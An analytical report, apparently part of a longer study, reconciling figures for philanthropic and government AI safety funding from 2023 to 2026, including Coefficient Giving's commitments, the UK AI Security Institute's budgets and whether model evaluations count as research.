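Small overlaps remain inside the philanthropic total. About $1.5 million of the second 2023 round came from the Future of Life Institute, which has its own row in the table. The 2024 round recommended $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, which also have their own rows. Counting all of this money twice would account for about half a percent of philanthropy's $415 million.

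The dataset leaves the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 figure blank because only an estimate of $20 million to $40 million for all its rounds was available. The fund later announced that its main round alone came to $63.64 million, more than it had organised in any previous year. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, funded the round with Tallinn, so anyone extending the dataset will have to check whether Coefficient Giving's 2026 total also includes his share.

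## What donors report for 2024 to 2026

The *Genealogy* has no AI total for Open Philanthropy in 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving put its AI safety commitments for that year at $351 million, more than the $339 million the *Genealogy* records from all governments over its whole period to June 2026. The two figures are reasonably comparable because both count most multi-year money in full when it is announced or signed for. The donor's commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, which exceeds the government total even after adding the roughly $82 million of American and British budgets that the dataset leaves out.

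Philanthropic funders have announced more AI safety funding than public funders over the whole period since 2023, provided Open Philanthropy's totals measure what they appear to measure. Those totals need checking, because published figures for its AI safety giving in 2024 alone range from $12 million to $168 million.

### Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving

The lowest figure comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which put Open Philanthropy's funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and oversight research looks for ways to check what the systems do. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, though a low figure does little to make the donor look good. The article cites the $12 million to show that Britain's £15 million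 ($20 million) was a meaningful addition. This compares the full budget of a public programme with one year of a donor's giving in a narrow category, which makes the public money look relatively large.

The $28 million figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Its author downloaded the public grants database, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and excluded those for policy. The author sorted most grants by name alone and expected some errors. The count seems to cover about ten months of the year. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do, received 68% of the money. The author projected $10.8 million for everything else over the full year. This is close to Transformer's $12 million, but the categories differ because the database count includes some fieldbuilding, which is recruiting, training and supporting people in the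 field.

The "about $50 million" that the *Genealogy* quotes comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote there that it had committed "roughly $50 million" to technical AI safety research projects. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024, so the earlier number was probably the same total, rounded up. McAleese's figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 is also $46 million, but the match is a coincidence.

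The $168 million figure comes from the September 2026 account and covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of it the other figures explain. Most of the amounts are calculated from the published numbers.

| What the step adds | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants in the database over ten months, without evaluations | 9 | 9 |
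| Evaluations and benchmarks over the same months | 19 | 28 |
| The rest of the year, at the same pace | 6 | 34 |
| Technical safety money missing from the database count | 12 | 46 |
| Security, fieldbuilding and anything else in the widest total | 122 | 168 |

Most of the missing $12 million is in technical research other than evaluations. The donor's totals leave about $21 million for this research, while the database count, extended to a full year, gives about $11 million. The difference for evaluations is about $2 million. Berger says the technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks in 2024, and the database projection is about $23 million.

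Several things could explain the gap. The organisation may have made many grants in November and December, or added some to the database late. A few technical grants may have been counted as policy. The organisation also generally leaves out of the database money it directs on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, because it doesn't want to take credit for their giving. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If the share was the same for technical safety, this omission would explain about $7 million of the gap. The share for AI may have been lower, since many of the outside donors that year gave to a new fund against lead poisoning.

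The $168 million figure is larger than the $46 million one mostly because it covers more kinds of work. Open Philanthropy had a separate team for building the field's capacity, which paid for courses, career advice and research mentorship. A count of technical grants alone leaves out that team's spending. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list forecasting, journalism about AI, policy research, fellowships and conferences among the work the donor considers relevant. All of this work aims to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so it fits the narrow sense of AI safety even where it isn't research.

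It is unclear whether the $168 million includes grants for AI policy, which the description doesn't mention. But the same account gives a grant to Epoch AI as an example of the growth, and one of the two people who recommended that grant, Luke Muehlhauser, has long run the donor's work on AI governance. That suggests the total includes at least some governance money.

The $168 million figure is plausible because it would be about a quarter of the more than $640 million that Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit* says it directed across all its causes in 2024. Without a published breakdown, though, outsiders cannot divide the remaining $122 million between security, fieldbuilding and policy, or tell how much of it never appeared in the database.

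McAleese's count for 2024 can't be reconciled with the donor's own total either, because that total is 50% larger than the $111.2 million he found for the entire field. A comparison that uses his figure therefore counts much less philanthropic money than the largest donor alone reports.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Subtracting Coefficient Giving's own $168 million leaves at least $280 million from other donors, far more than any itemised tally shows. The ratio is a rough figure mentioned in passing in a fundraising article, and it probably rests on a broader definition than the tallies use.

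The $46 million figure is the fairer comparison if the government total covers only research grants, while $168 million is fairer if that total covers a safety institute's whole budget, including staff who write policy advice or run training.

### Growth since 2024

The donor's published series look like this, in millions of dollars. The third row is the difference between the first two.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
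|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Technical safety alone | 46 | 157 | No figure |
| Everything else in the wider total | 122 | 194 | No figure |
| Biosecurity, reported separately | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |

Technical safety funding more than tripled in 2025, partly because it started from a low base, while the rest grew by about 60%. In the database count, technical grants other than evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, before the projected $10.8 million for 2024. Berger said that the 2024 pace was too slow in retrospect. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and said the organisation was now catching up. The growth in 2025 came from a call for proposals and a quicker approval process, and the technical team made more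 than 200 grants.

Neither the donor nor most other people predicted the jump in 2026. In its annual letter in March, the donor warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would spend time creating new organisations that could use larger sums later. By May, in a recruitment post called *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its AI teams said they expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, plus more from dozens of donors they advise. In September the organisation said it was on track to commit over $1 billion. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

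The September account gives two main reasons for the speed. Its author, who runs the AI and biosecurity grantmaking, thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She also expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well.

All of these figures are commitments, so the amount recipients can spend grows more slowly. If every commitment were split equally over two years, starting in the year the donor signed it, grantees would have about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026, which is about a third less than the headline figure for 2026. If the commitments were split over three years, grantees would have just over $500 million in 2026, roughly half the headline figure. Both 2026 amounts are more than the donor committed in all of 2025.

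### The largest grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that covers AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental alignment research. The grant became public in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160 million commitment* (2026), so the August total probably doesn't include it. If so, the grant and the August total together make up about half of the billion dollars expected for the year.

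Only part of the $160 million is firm. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The announcement doesn't give the grant's length. Over three years, the whole grant would average about $53 million a year and the base $36 million; over five years, $32 million and about $22 million. Resolution will also pass some of the base on to other researchers, so adding its grants to Coefficient Giving's would count that money twice.

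Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist of AISI. 80,000 Hours describes him as Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist. Resolution said at its launch that its other founders include two members of AISI's alignment team, which ran AISI's Alignment Project, and that more of the team's researchers have joined since.

The move makes funding a less reliable measure of which sector does the work. Some of the most experienced people on the British public payroll left for an organisation that, at least to begin with, depends entirely on one philanthropic funder. Resolution's grant is worth more than two years of AISI's budget of about £50 million. No government cut its spending when they left, so the public total stayed the same even though philanthropy now paid for their expertise.

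The next two grants, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, are easier to compare with yearly budgets. Epoch's renewal is more than double what the donor gave it in the previous four years combined, so the donor's yearly support is now at least two and a half times its earlier average. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a grant of $36 million to Redwood in early September. Adding this to the $70 million could count the same money twice, because the two may not be separate awards.

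Funding for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, shows how multi-year commitments and overlapping reports can distort totals. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for the group, according to a copy of the database entry in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. Open Philanthropy's 2025 total presumably includes the full amount, though the grant provides less than $10 million a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) then announced more than $30 million from several funders for the same year, and Open Philanthropy's grant may make up nearly all of it. The funders listed also include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown institute founded with Open Philanthropy money. Adding up figures from both recipients' announcements and donors' databases could therefore count some of these dollars two or three times.

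### Adding up the funder bulletin

The funder bulletin from mid-2026 is the broadest recent list of donors. It is meant for people seeking grants, places to donate or jobs in grantmaking, and many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The table gives its estimates for AI safety in millions of dollars and adds totals. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent projects.

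| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How firm the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 2025 from public grants; 2026 matches the donor's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of 2026, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from grants so far and a plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 2026 from a job advertisement |
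| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned range of 20 to 40 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | New fund in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2026 is a guess |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | none given | A third of the money raised over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of 2026, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | A plan to give ten times as much as before |
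| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | none given | No recent payout report |
| Sum | 554 | 1,780 | |

The three largest rows account for 90% of the 2026 sum, and two of them are weak estimates. Longview's figure is double the increase in a counter on its website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling assumes that the counter will rise as much in the second half of the year as in the first, and one or two big gifts in the spring would make that wrong. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from $130 million in grants it had announced and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes.

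At least one row of the bulletin is already out of date because its estimate is too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 was $63.64 million, more than twice the bulletin's estimate for the fund's whole year, though Moskovitz's share of the round may overlap with Coefficient Giving's row.

The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the donor's own figure of $351 million. The bulletin's figure is the sum of 226 public grants from two of the donor's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general and may include grants that have little to do with AI. The donor's total may also leave out some policy grants. Public grants added up to far less than the donor's total for 2024 but more than its total for 2025, so the difference isn't a reliable basis for correcting other years.

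The rows probably overlap more in 2026 than before. Lightcone Commons takes its initial funding from Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom also have gifts counted in other rows. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors and refers some of them to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. If Coefficient Giving's totals include gifts it recommends to these donors, the same gift could appear under both Coefficient Giving and the fund.

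Using $351 million for Coefficient Giving and dropping every fund that may pass on money already counted in another row gives a stricter total of about $426 million for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2026. This excludes too much of Longview's funding, since many of its clients presumably have no other row in the table. Philanthropy's total for 2025 therefore probably lies between $426 million and $554 million, though much of it is payable in later years. The range for 2026 is mostly a forecast.

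### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, mostly OpenAI shares and rights to buy more, according to *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), a Chinese post about the Foundation's tax filing. The post also says that no rule requires the Foundation to spend a minimum percentage each year. It is labelled as written by AI from public information, so its figures need to be checked against the filing.

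*OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a companion post with the same label, reports that the Foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. Of the 2025 money, $40.5 million went to 208 American nonprofits for community projects, with no conditions on its use. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, which is consistent with the zero that the funder bulletin records for AI safety. 产经前哨 claims that the 2025 grants included projects on AI risk, but if so, the amounts were tiny.

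Giving rose sharply in 2026. Both posts report that the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars of it. They describe the eight months differently, and only the version that places them in 2026 fits the small total for 2025. Neither figure shows how much went to AI safety. AI resilience is one of the Foundation's three priority programmes, and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

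The Foundation could therefore be one of the largest AI safety funders of 2026 or a fairly minor one. The $250 million in the bulletin would be a quarter of the approved grants, which is a reasonable guess, but no published breakdown supports it yet.

If funding is classified by who gives it, the OpenAI Foundation's grants count as philanthropy. The best argument against this is that the Foundation is too close to the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, runs its AI resilience team, and the Foundation's grants can grow only if OpenAI does well. A researcher with a Foundation grant may hesitate to publish something that hurts OpenAI's share price, as an employee might.

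Dependence on AI wealth can't by itself decide whether the OpenAI Foundation's grants count as philanthropy, because other donors also hold AI wealth. Cari Tuna and Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to charity, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Excluding every donor with AI shares would remove much of the philanthropic funding from the count. The OpenAI Foundation differs from the other donors in its close tie to a single company. A sensible compromise is to count its grants as philanthropy but list them separately, so that readers can subtract them. Without them, the bulletin's sum for 2026 falls from $1.78 billion to $1.53 billion, and the sum for 2025 doesn't change.

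Money from OpenAI the company counts as corporate funding. This includes a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, which the company announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It also includes a $1 billion offer to organisations that protect critical services, which The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The company is offering them subsidised access to its own cybersecurity tools, with training and support. This offer is easy to confuse with the $1 billion of grants that the Foundation approved, or with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for the same year.

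### Money that depends on share prices

Stan reported in September 2026 that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both complete their stock market listings. Berger presents the figure as a projection from a model. It covers giving to every cause, and AI safety might get only a small part.

Anthropic has since gone public, as Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, noted in late November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Even so, the first question on his list for the field was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, and got an answer of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

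A fall like that would do the most damage to pledges, as the collapse of FTX did, and to grants that donors have not signed. Coefficient Giving is less exposed, because Good Ventures already held about $10 billion in late 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has no similar reserve if most of its assets are OpenAI shares, so its planned giving is the least certain of the large amounts in the 2026 total.

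## Safety institute budgets: does testing models count as research?

Most of the government money in narrow counts of AI safety goes to safety institutes, and Britain's AISI gets by far the largest share. Much of AISI's work consists of evaluations, in which testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network and record how often it succeeds. Some people regard this as research, while others think it is closer to inspecting a product. Leaving out the money spent on such tests could cut the British total by half or more.

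### AISI's budget since 2023

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the British government announced £100 million in April 2023. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats AISI's latest name change, from "Safety" to "Security", as part of a wider political retreat. AISI's budget is weaker evidence of a retreat than the name change is.

AISI got its first published budget for a single year in April 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated it £66 million for the financial year to March 2026. In June the government promised another £240 million in its Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October DSIT (2025) split this into £60 million for each of the four years to March 2030, to "maintain current operations".

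| Period | £ million | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2023 | 100 | Announced total, no period stated |
| 2025/26 | 66 | Yearly allocation |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 60 a year | Plan, 240 in total |
| Added in October 2026 | 120 | Announced total, no period stated |

These figures are all budgets, and DSIT warns that it may move money between years and that its plans may not match what it spends. Actual spending is hard to trace because AISI is a directorate inside the department, not a separate body with its own accounts. The spending overview in the department's annual report, DSIT (2026), has a figure for ARIA, the agency for high-risk research, but none for AISI. The breakdown of planned spending for 2026/27 that DSIT sent to Parliament has no line for AISI either.

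Actual spending can fall well short of the plan. ARIA spent £152 million in 2025/26, 17% less than the £184 million it had planned. If AISI underspent by the same proportion, it used about £55 million of its £66 million, but the accounts don't show whether it did.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million per financial year, probably because the page was out of date. The planned figure had dropped to £60 million two months earlier. The *Genealogy*'s figure of about £50 million a year is too low for either year.

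### How long the first £100 million lasted

Whether governments lead in 2023 depends on how long the taskforce's £100 million lasted. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives two accounts of the money. In one place it describes the £100 million as "secured until 2030", which would be less than £15 million a year. Elsewhere it treats the £100 million as an initial investment, with a further government promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

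AISI could hardly get £66 million in 2025/26 if £100 million had to last until 2030, so only the version with the promise fits the later budgets. The taskforce money therefore probably covered the two years to March 2025, at an average of £50 million a year. If funding had already reached £60 million to £66 million in 2024/25, the year before got £34 million to £40 million.

Nine months of that earlier financial year fell in calendar 2023. On these assumptions, the taskforce spent £26 million to £38 million in 2023, or about $32 million to $47 million at the exchange rate then. Adding the $11 million of other public money in McAleese's table brings the public total to between $43 million and $58 million. The three philanthropic funds provided roughly $80 million, which is still $22 million to $37 million more.

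Counting the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 could close that gap. The summit cost the department £27.7 million, about $35 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Adding that would bring the public total to between $78 million and $93 million, level with the three funds or ahead of them. But if the money came out of the taskforce's £100 million, some of it would be counted twice.

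A two-day diplomatic summit isn't research, so it falls outside McAleese's definition. Including it makes more sense in a tally of all AI safety work, since Coefficient Giving counts conferences as relevant work. Either way, the summit should have its own line so readers can exclude it.

### The October 2026 increase

In mid-2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thought AISI was politically vulnerable. Its researcher Sammy Martin wrote in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that support had weakened under the current government and that ministers could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. The charity gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety infrastructure.

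A few months later the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI in the Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. This is a 50% increase on the £240 million already planned. AISI will have £100 million a year if the new money runs from April 2027 to March 2030, or £120 million a year if it lasts only two years.

Recent comparisons may not yet include the increase. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which matches the old plan of £60 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million).

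techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body for British technology firms, lists more than £415 million for AI security in the Budget, and AISI's £120 million is only 29% of it. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That fits the narrow sense of AI safety because it concerns loss of control, but it looks more like emergency response than research.

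Announced funding for AISI from April 2023 to March 2030 totals £526 million, or about $706 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that to AI safety in 2026 alone.

### What AISI spends it on

The department doesn't publicly break down its spending into model testing, in-house research, staff and computing. Only some grant programmes have public totals, so the rest has to be estimated roughly from headcounts.

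AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Assuming each costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, 100 technical staff would cost £20 million a year, or 30% of the 2025/26 budget. The cost per person could be higher, because AISI has to pay competitive salaries to people who could work at AI companies. Even at £300,000 each, more than half the budget would remain for other staff, computing, contractors and grants.

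The outside grants are fairly small. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million DSIT programme, open to researchers and non-profits worldwide, with awards of up to £200,000. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the Alignment Project at over £15 million, from several backers. If AISI paid the combined £20 million in one year, grants would be 30% of its 2025/26 budget. Spread over three years, they would be about 10% of that budget a year.

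The research agenda doesn't separate testing from other research either. Its work on alignment, for example, covers both measuring how reliably AI systems behave as intended and finding ways to improve that. Its work on control is about how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers wanted. If a researcher finds a flaw in a safeguard and then designs a better one, an outsider can't know how the work was split unless the researcher records the time spent on each task.

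Some of the institute's early spending may also fall outside the narrow definition. In 2023 it pledged to study bias and misinformation, but when it changed its name in February 2025, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget since then is therefore more comparable to donors' totals under the narrow definition.

### The £1.5 billion of public computing

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing through two programmes. One is the AI Research Resource, which provides supercomputers to British researchers, and the other is meant to build even larger machines. Adding the £1.5 billion to AISI's budget would make the institute look more than twenty times as large. Most tallies leave it out, and there are good reasons to do so.

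The £1.5 billion is the value of whole machines that AISI shares with other users. Priority access puts its researchers near the front of the queue, but they don't necessarily use most of the capacity. DSIT places the AI Research Resource in the budget of UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, so adding that funder's AI spending to the value of AISI's access would count the same computers twice.

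Not all of the money buys computing that AISI can use today. In March 2024, ministers were still looking for places to put a £500 million expansion, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The department's latest accounts describe a £1 billion commitment to increase capacity twentyfold.

In principle, a tally should count the computing AISI actually uses. Suppose £1.5 billion of machines last five years and so cost £300 million a year, before electricity and staff. If AISI used 5% of them, it would get £15 million of computing a year. If it used 20%, it would get £60 million, as much as its planned budget.

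Without a figure for AISI's use of computing, the best option is to leave it out of the tally and note the omission. This slightly overstates philanthropy's share, because donors' totals include grants that pay for computing, such as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

### Why testing might count as research

The British government treats all of AISI's work as research. DSIT funds the whole institute from its research and development budget, and a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) called AISI's model testing "ground-breaking scientific research". The minister Feryal Clark said that AISI researches the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). These labels do little to settle whether testing is research, since ministers like to announce record research budgets and counting AISI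 as research raises the total.

AISI's published work is better evidence. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and built Inspect, a free platform that other researchers can use to run evaluations. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament, a minister gave Inspect as an example of how the institute helps outside safety researchers.

Tests of particular models have also produced general findings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A narrower gap leaves governments less time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, so the finding is useful beyond the models tested. AISI's experiments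 on how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science*.

Donors' totals include evaluations too. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to develop or run tests of whether models manipulate people. Both groups were doing this for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI law. The charity also gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition. CAISI has adopted the coalition's standard format, which makes test results easier to compare.

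It would be inconsistent to count a donor's grant for tests that a regulator will use but exclude the same tests when a government pays for them. Excluding all evaluations would also leave out too much of the largest donor's budget, since more than half of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money for 2024 went to benchmarks.

### Why it might not

People who want to exclude testing from research can compare it to crash testing. A US federal agency crashes new cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. This makes cars safer, but running the standard test on a new car doesn't usually teach engineers how to build a better one. Some of AISI's work is similar, especially when it runs existing tests on a new AI model before release and reports the results to the developer and the government.

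Unlike most inspectors, AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, and developers give it access voluntarily. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, described its work as "rigorous, scientific research". The lack of legal powers doesn't prove that the tests are research, because inspections can also be voluntary.

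A more serious objection is that outsiders can't take part in much of the testing or see all of the results. A government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A university researcher who wants to study an unreleased model can't simply apply to AISI for access.

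In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Viscount Camrose said the institute would publish findings where appropriate, given limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Publishing instructions for using a model in a cyberattack could help attackers. But other scientists can't check or build on results they never see, so money spent on unpublished work is less useful to the wider field than an ordinary research grant of the same size.

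These objections are stronger against counting all testing as research than against counting it as AI safety. A confidential test that leads a company to fix a dangerous model is plainly AI safety in the narrow sense, and much of the work in donors' wider totals isn't research either. To be consistent, a comparison of all AI safety spending should include evaluations in both the public and philanthropic totals, and a comparison of other research should exclude them from both. Founders Pledge also says that AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office need outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates, so at least some evaluation work involves people beyond their own staff.

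### AISI's total with testing in and out

AISI doesn't publish its evaluation budget, so any total that excludes testing has to assume how the budget is split. The table applies three assumed splits to the £66 million for 2025/26, converted at the October 2026 exchange rate. The last row counts only the £20 million of grant programmes described above, paid either over three years or in one, and treats the whole sum as AISI's.

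| What counts | £ million | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| The whole budget | 66 | 89 |
| Without testing, if it takes a third | 44 | 59 |
| Without testing, if it takes half | 33 | 44 |
| Without testing, if it takes two thirds | 22 | 30 |
| Outside grants only | 7 to 20 | 9 to 27 |

The amounts left after removing testing still include administrative and policy staff, so they are not pure research budgets.

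For 2025, none of these choices puts AISI ahead of the largest donor. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year, almost four times AISI's whole budget. Spreading the donor's commitments over two years reduces its figure to about $260 million, still nearly three times AISI's budget.

The choice matters more for 2024. If AISI's budget was £50 million to £66 million, that is about $62 million to $82 million at the $1.25 rate used for that period. This is more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety, but less than half of its widest total, $168 million. The widest total is the fairer comparison with an institute's whole budget.

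Even with evaluations excluded from both budgets, Britain's AISI may have spent more on technical safety research in 2024 than Open Philanthropy, the largest donor. Open Philanthropy's technical funding that year was about $21 million without evaluations. AISI would have matched that if it spent between a quarter and a third of its budget on technical research other than testing, which seems quite possible given its work on alignment, control and safeguards. Open Philanthropy spent more on AI safety work overall.

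### Institutes in other countries

In 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science secretary, told a House of Commons committee that the country was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". The known budgets of other safety institutes are consistent with this, though they don't cover everything governments spend on AI safety. The table converts budgets to yearly figures where the period they cover is known, and uses the *Genealogy*'s exchange rates for Canada and Australia.

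| Institute | Stated funding | $ million a year | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million for 2026/27 | 81 | Excludes the October 2026 increase |
| US CAISI | $10 million appropriated each year | 10 | Bills for $20 million or $100 million a year are only proposals |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 | Spread evenly over the period |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 5 | Spread evenly over the period |
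| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Period unknown | Also enforces the EU's AI law |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up a centre in 2022 | Period unknown | The centre has a wider remit than advanced AI |
| Japan | Unclear | Unknown | Works on evaluations and standards |
| South Korea | No sum in the 2024 comparison | Unknown | Had announced little detail by then |

CAISI and the Canadian and Australian institutes together have about $22 million a year, just over a quarter of AISI's planned budget. Even if their budgets were twice as large, AISI would still have most of the money in the rows with a known yearly figure.

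The American centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press reports that it has no permanent leader, has lost staff and has stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials say that officials there now report informally to a White House office. These changes weaken the argument that the centre's testing produces public knowledge, but its $10 million a year is too little to change which sector leads. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

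The EU AI Office is the hardest to classify. The Centre for Future Generations puts the Office's initial budget at €46.5 million, which came from existing EU budgets. Counting the whole sum as safety research would be a mistake, because it pays for far more than safety tests. The Office also draws up codes of practice, develops standards and enforces the law, and since August 2026 it has had binding powers over the developers of advanced models. The *Genealogy* records €9.08 million for the Office, about a fifth of the initial budget, and this is probably the safer figure for narrow counts.

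Singapore has a similar problem. Its Digital Trust Centre received a set-up grant of S$50 million (then about $37 million) in 2022, before any country had an AI safety institute. The centre works on designing and deploying trustworthy AI as well as on testing. Spread over five years, the grant would come to $7.4 million a year, but only part of that would fit the narrow definition. It is also unclear how much money remained when the centre became the country's safety institute.

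### ARIA's research programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme belongs in the narrow public total whether or not testing counts as research. It funds research into mathematically rigorous ways to show that advanced AI systems are safe, and it isn't part of a safety institute. Its budget is £59 million, but that total doesn't show how many years it covers. The annual figure would be just under £20 million over three years, just under £15 million over four, or about £12 million over five.

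Only this ARIA programme should count as AI safety funding, since the agency funds high-risk research in many fields. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's yearly budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and counting all of it would include a lot of unrelated science. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so the entries for ARIA and the project may overlap.

With the four-year figure for ARIA, the two main British sources of narrow-sense funding total about £81 million ($108 million) for 2025/26. Excluding half of AISI's budget as testing reduces this to £48 million ($64 million).

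## Broad trustworthy-AI programmes

AISI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme together have about $108 million a year, which is small next to what governments spend on AI research in general. Some of that research is AI safety in the broad sense. If it is counted, governments were probably funding more AI safety work than philanthropies by 2022, and possibly as early as 2019.

### How much AI research governments pay for

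Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, including $15.9 billion in grants. Most of the rest is contracts, which can include AI systems that agencies buy for their own use, so grants are the better guide to research spending. Grants totalled $5.05 billion in 2024, with 42% coming from the Department of Health and Human Services and 38% from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

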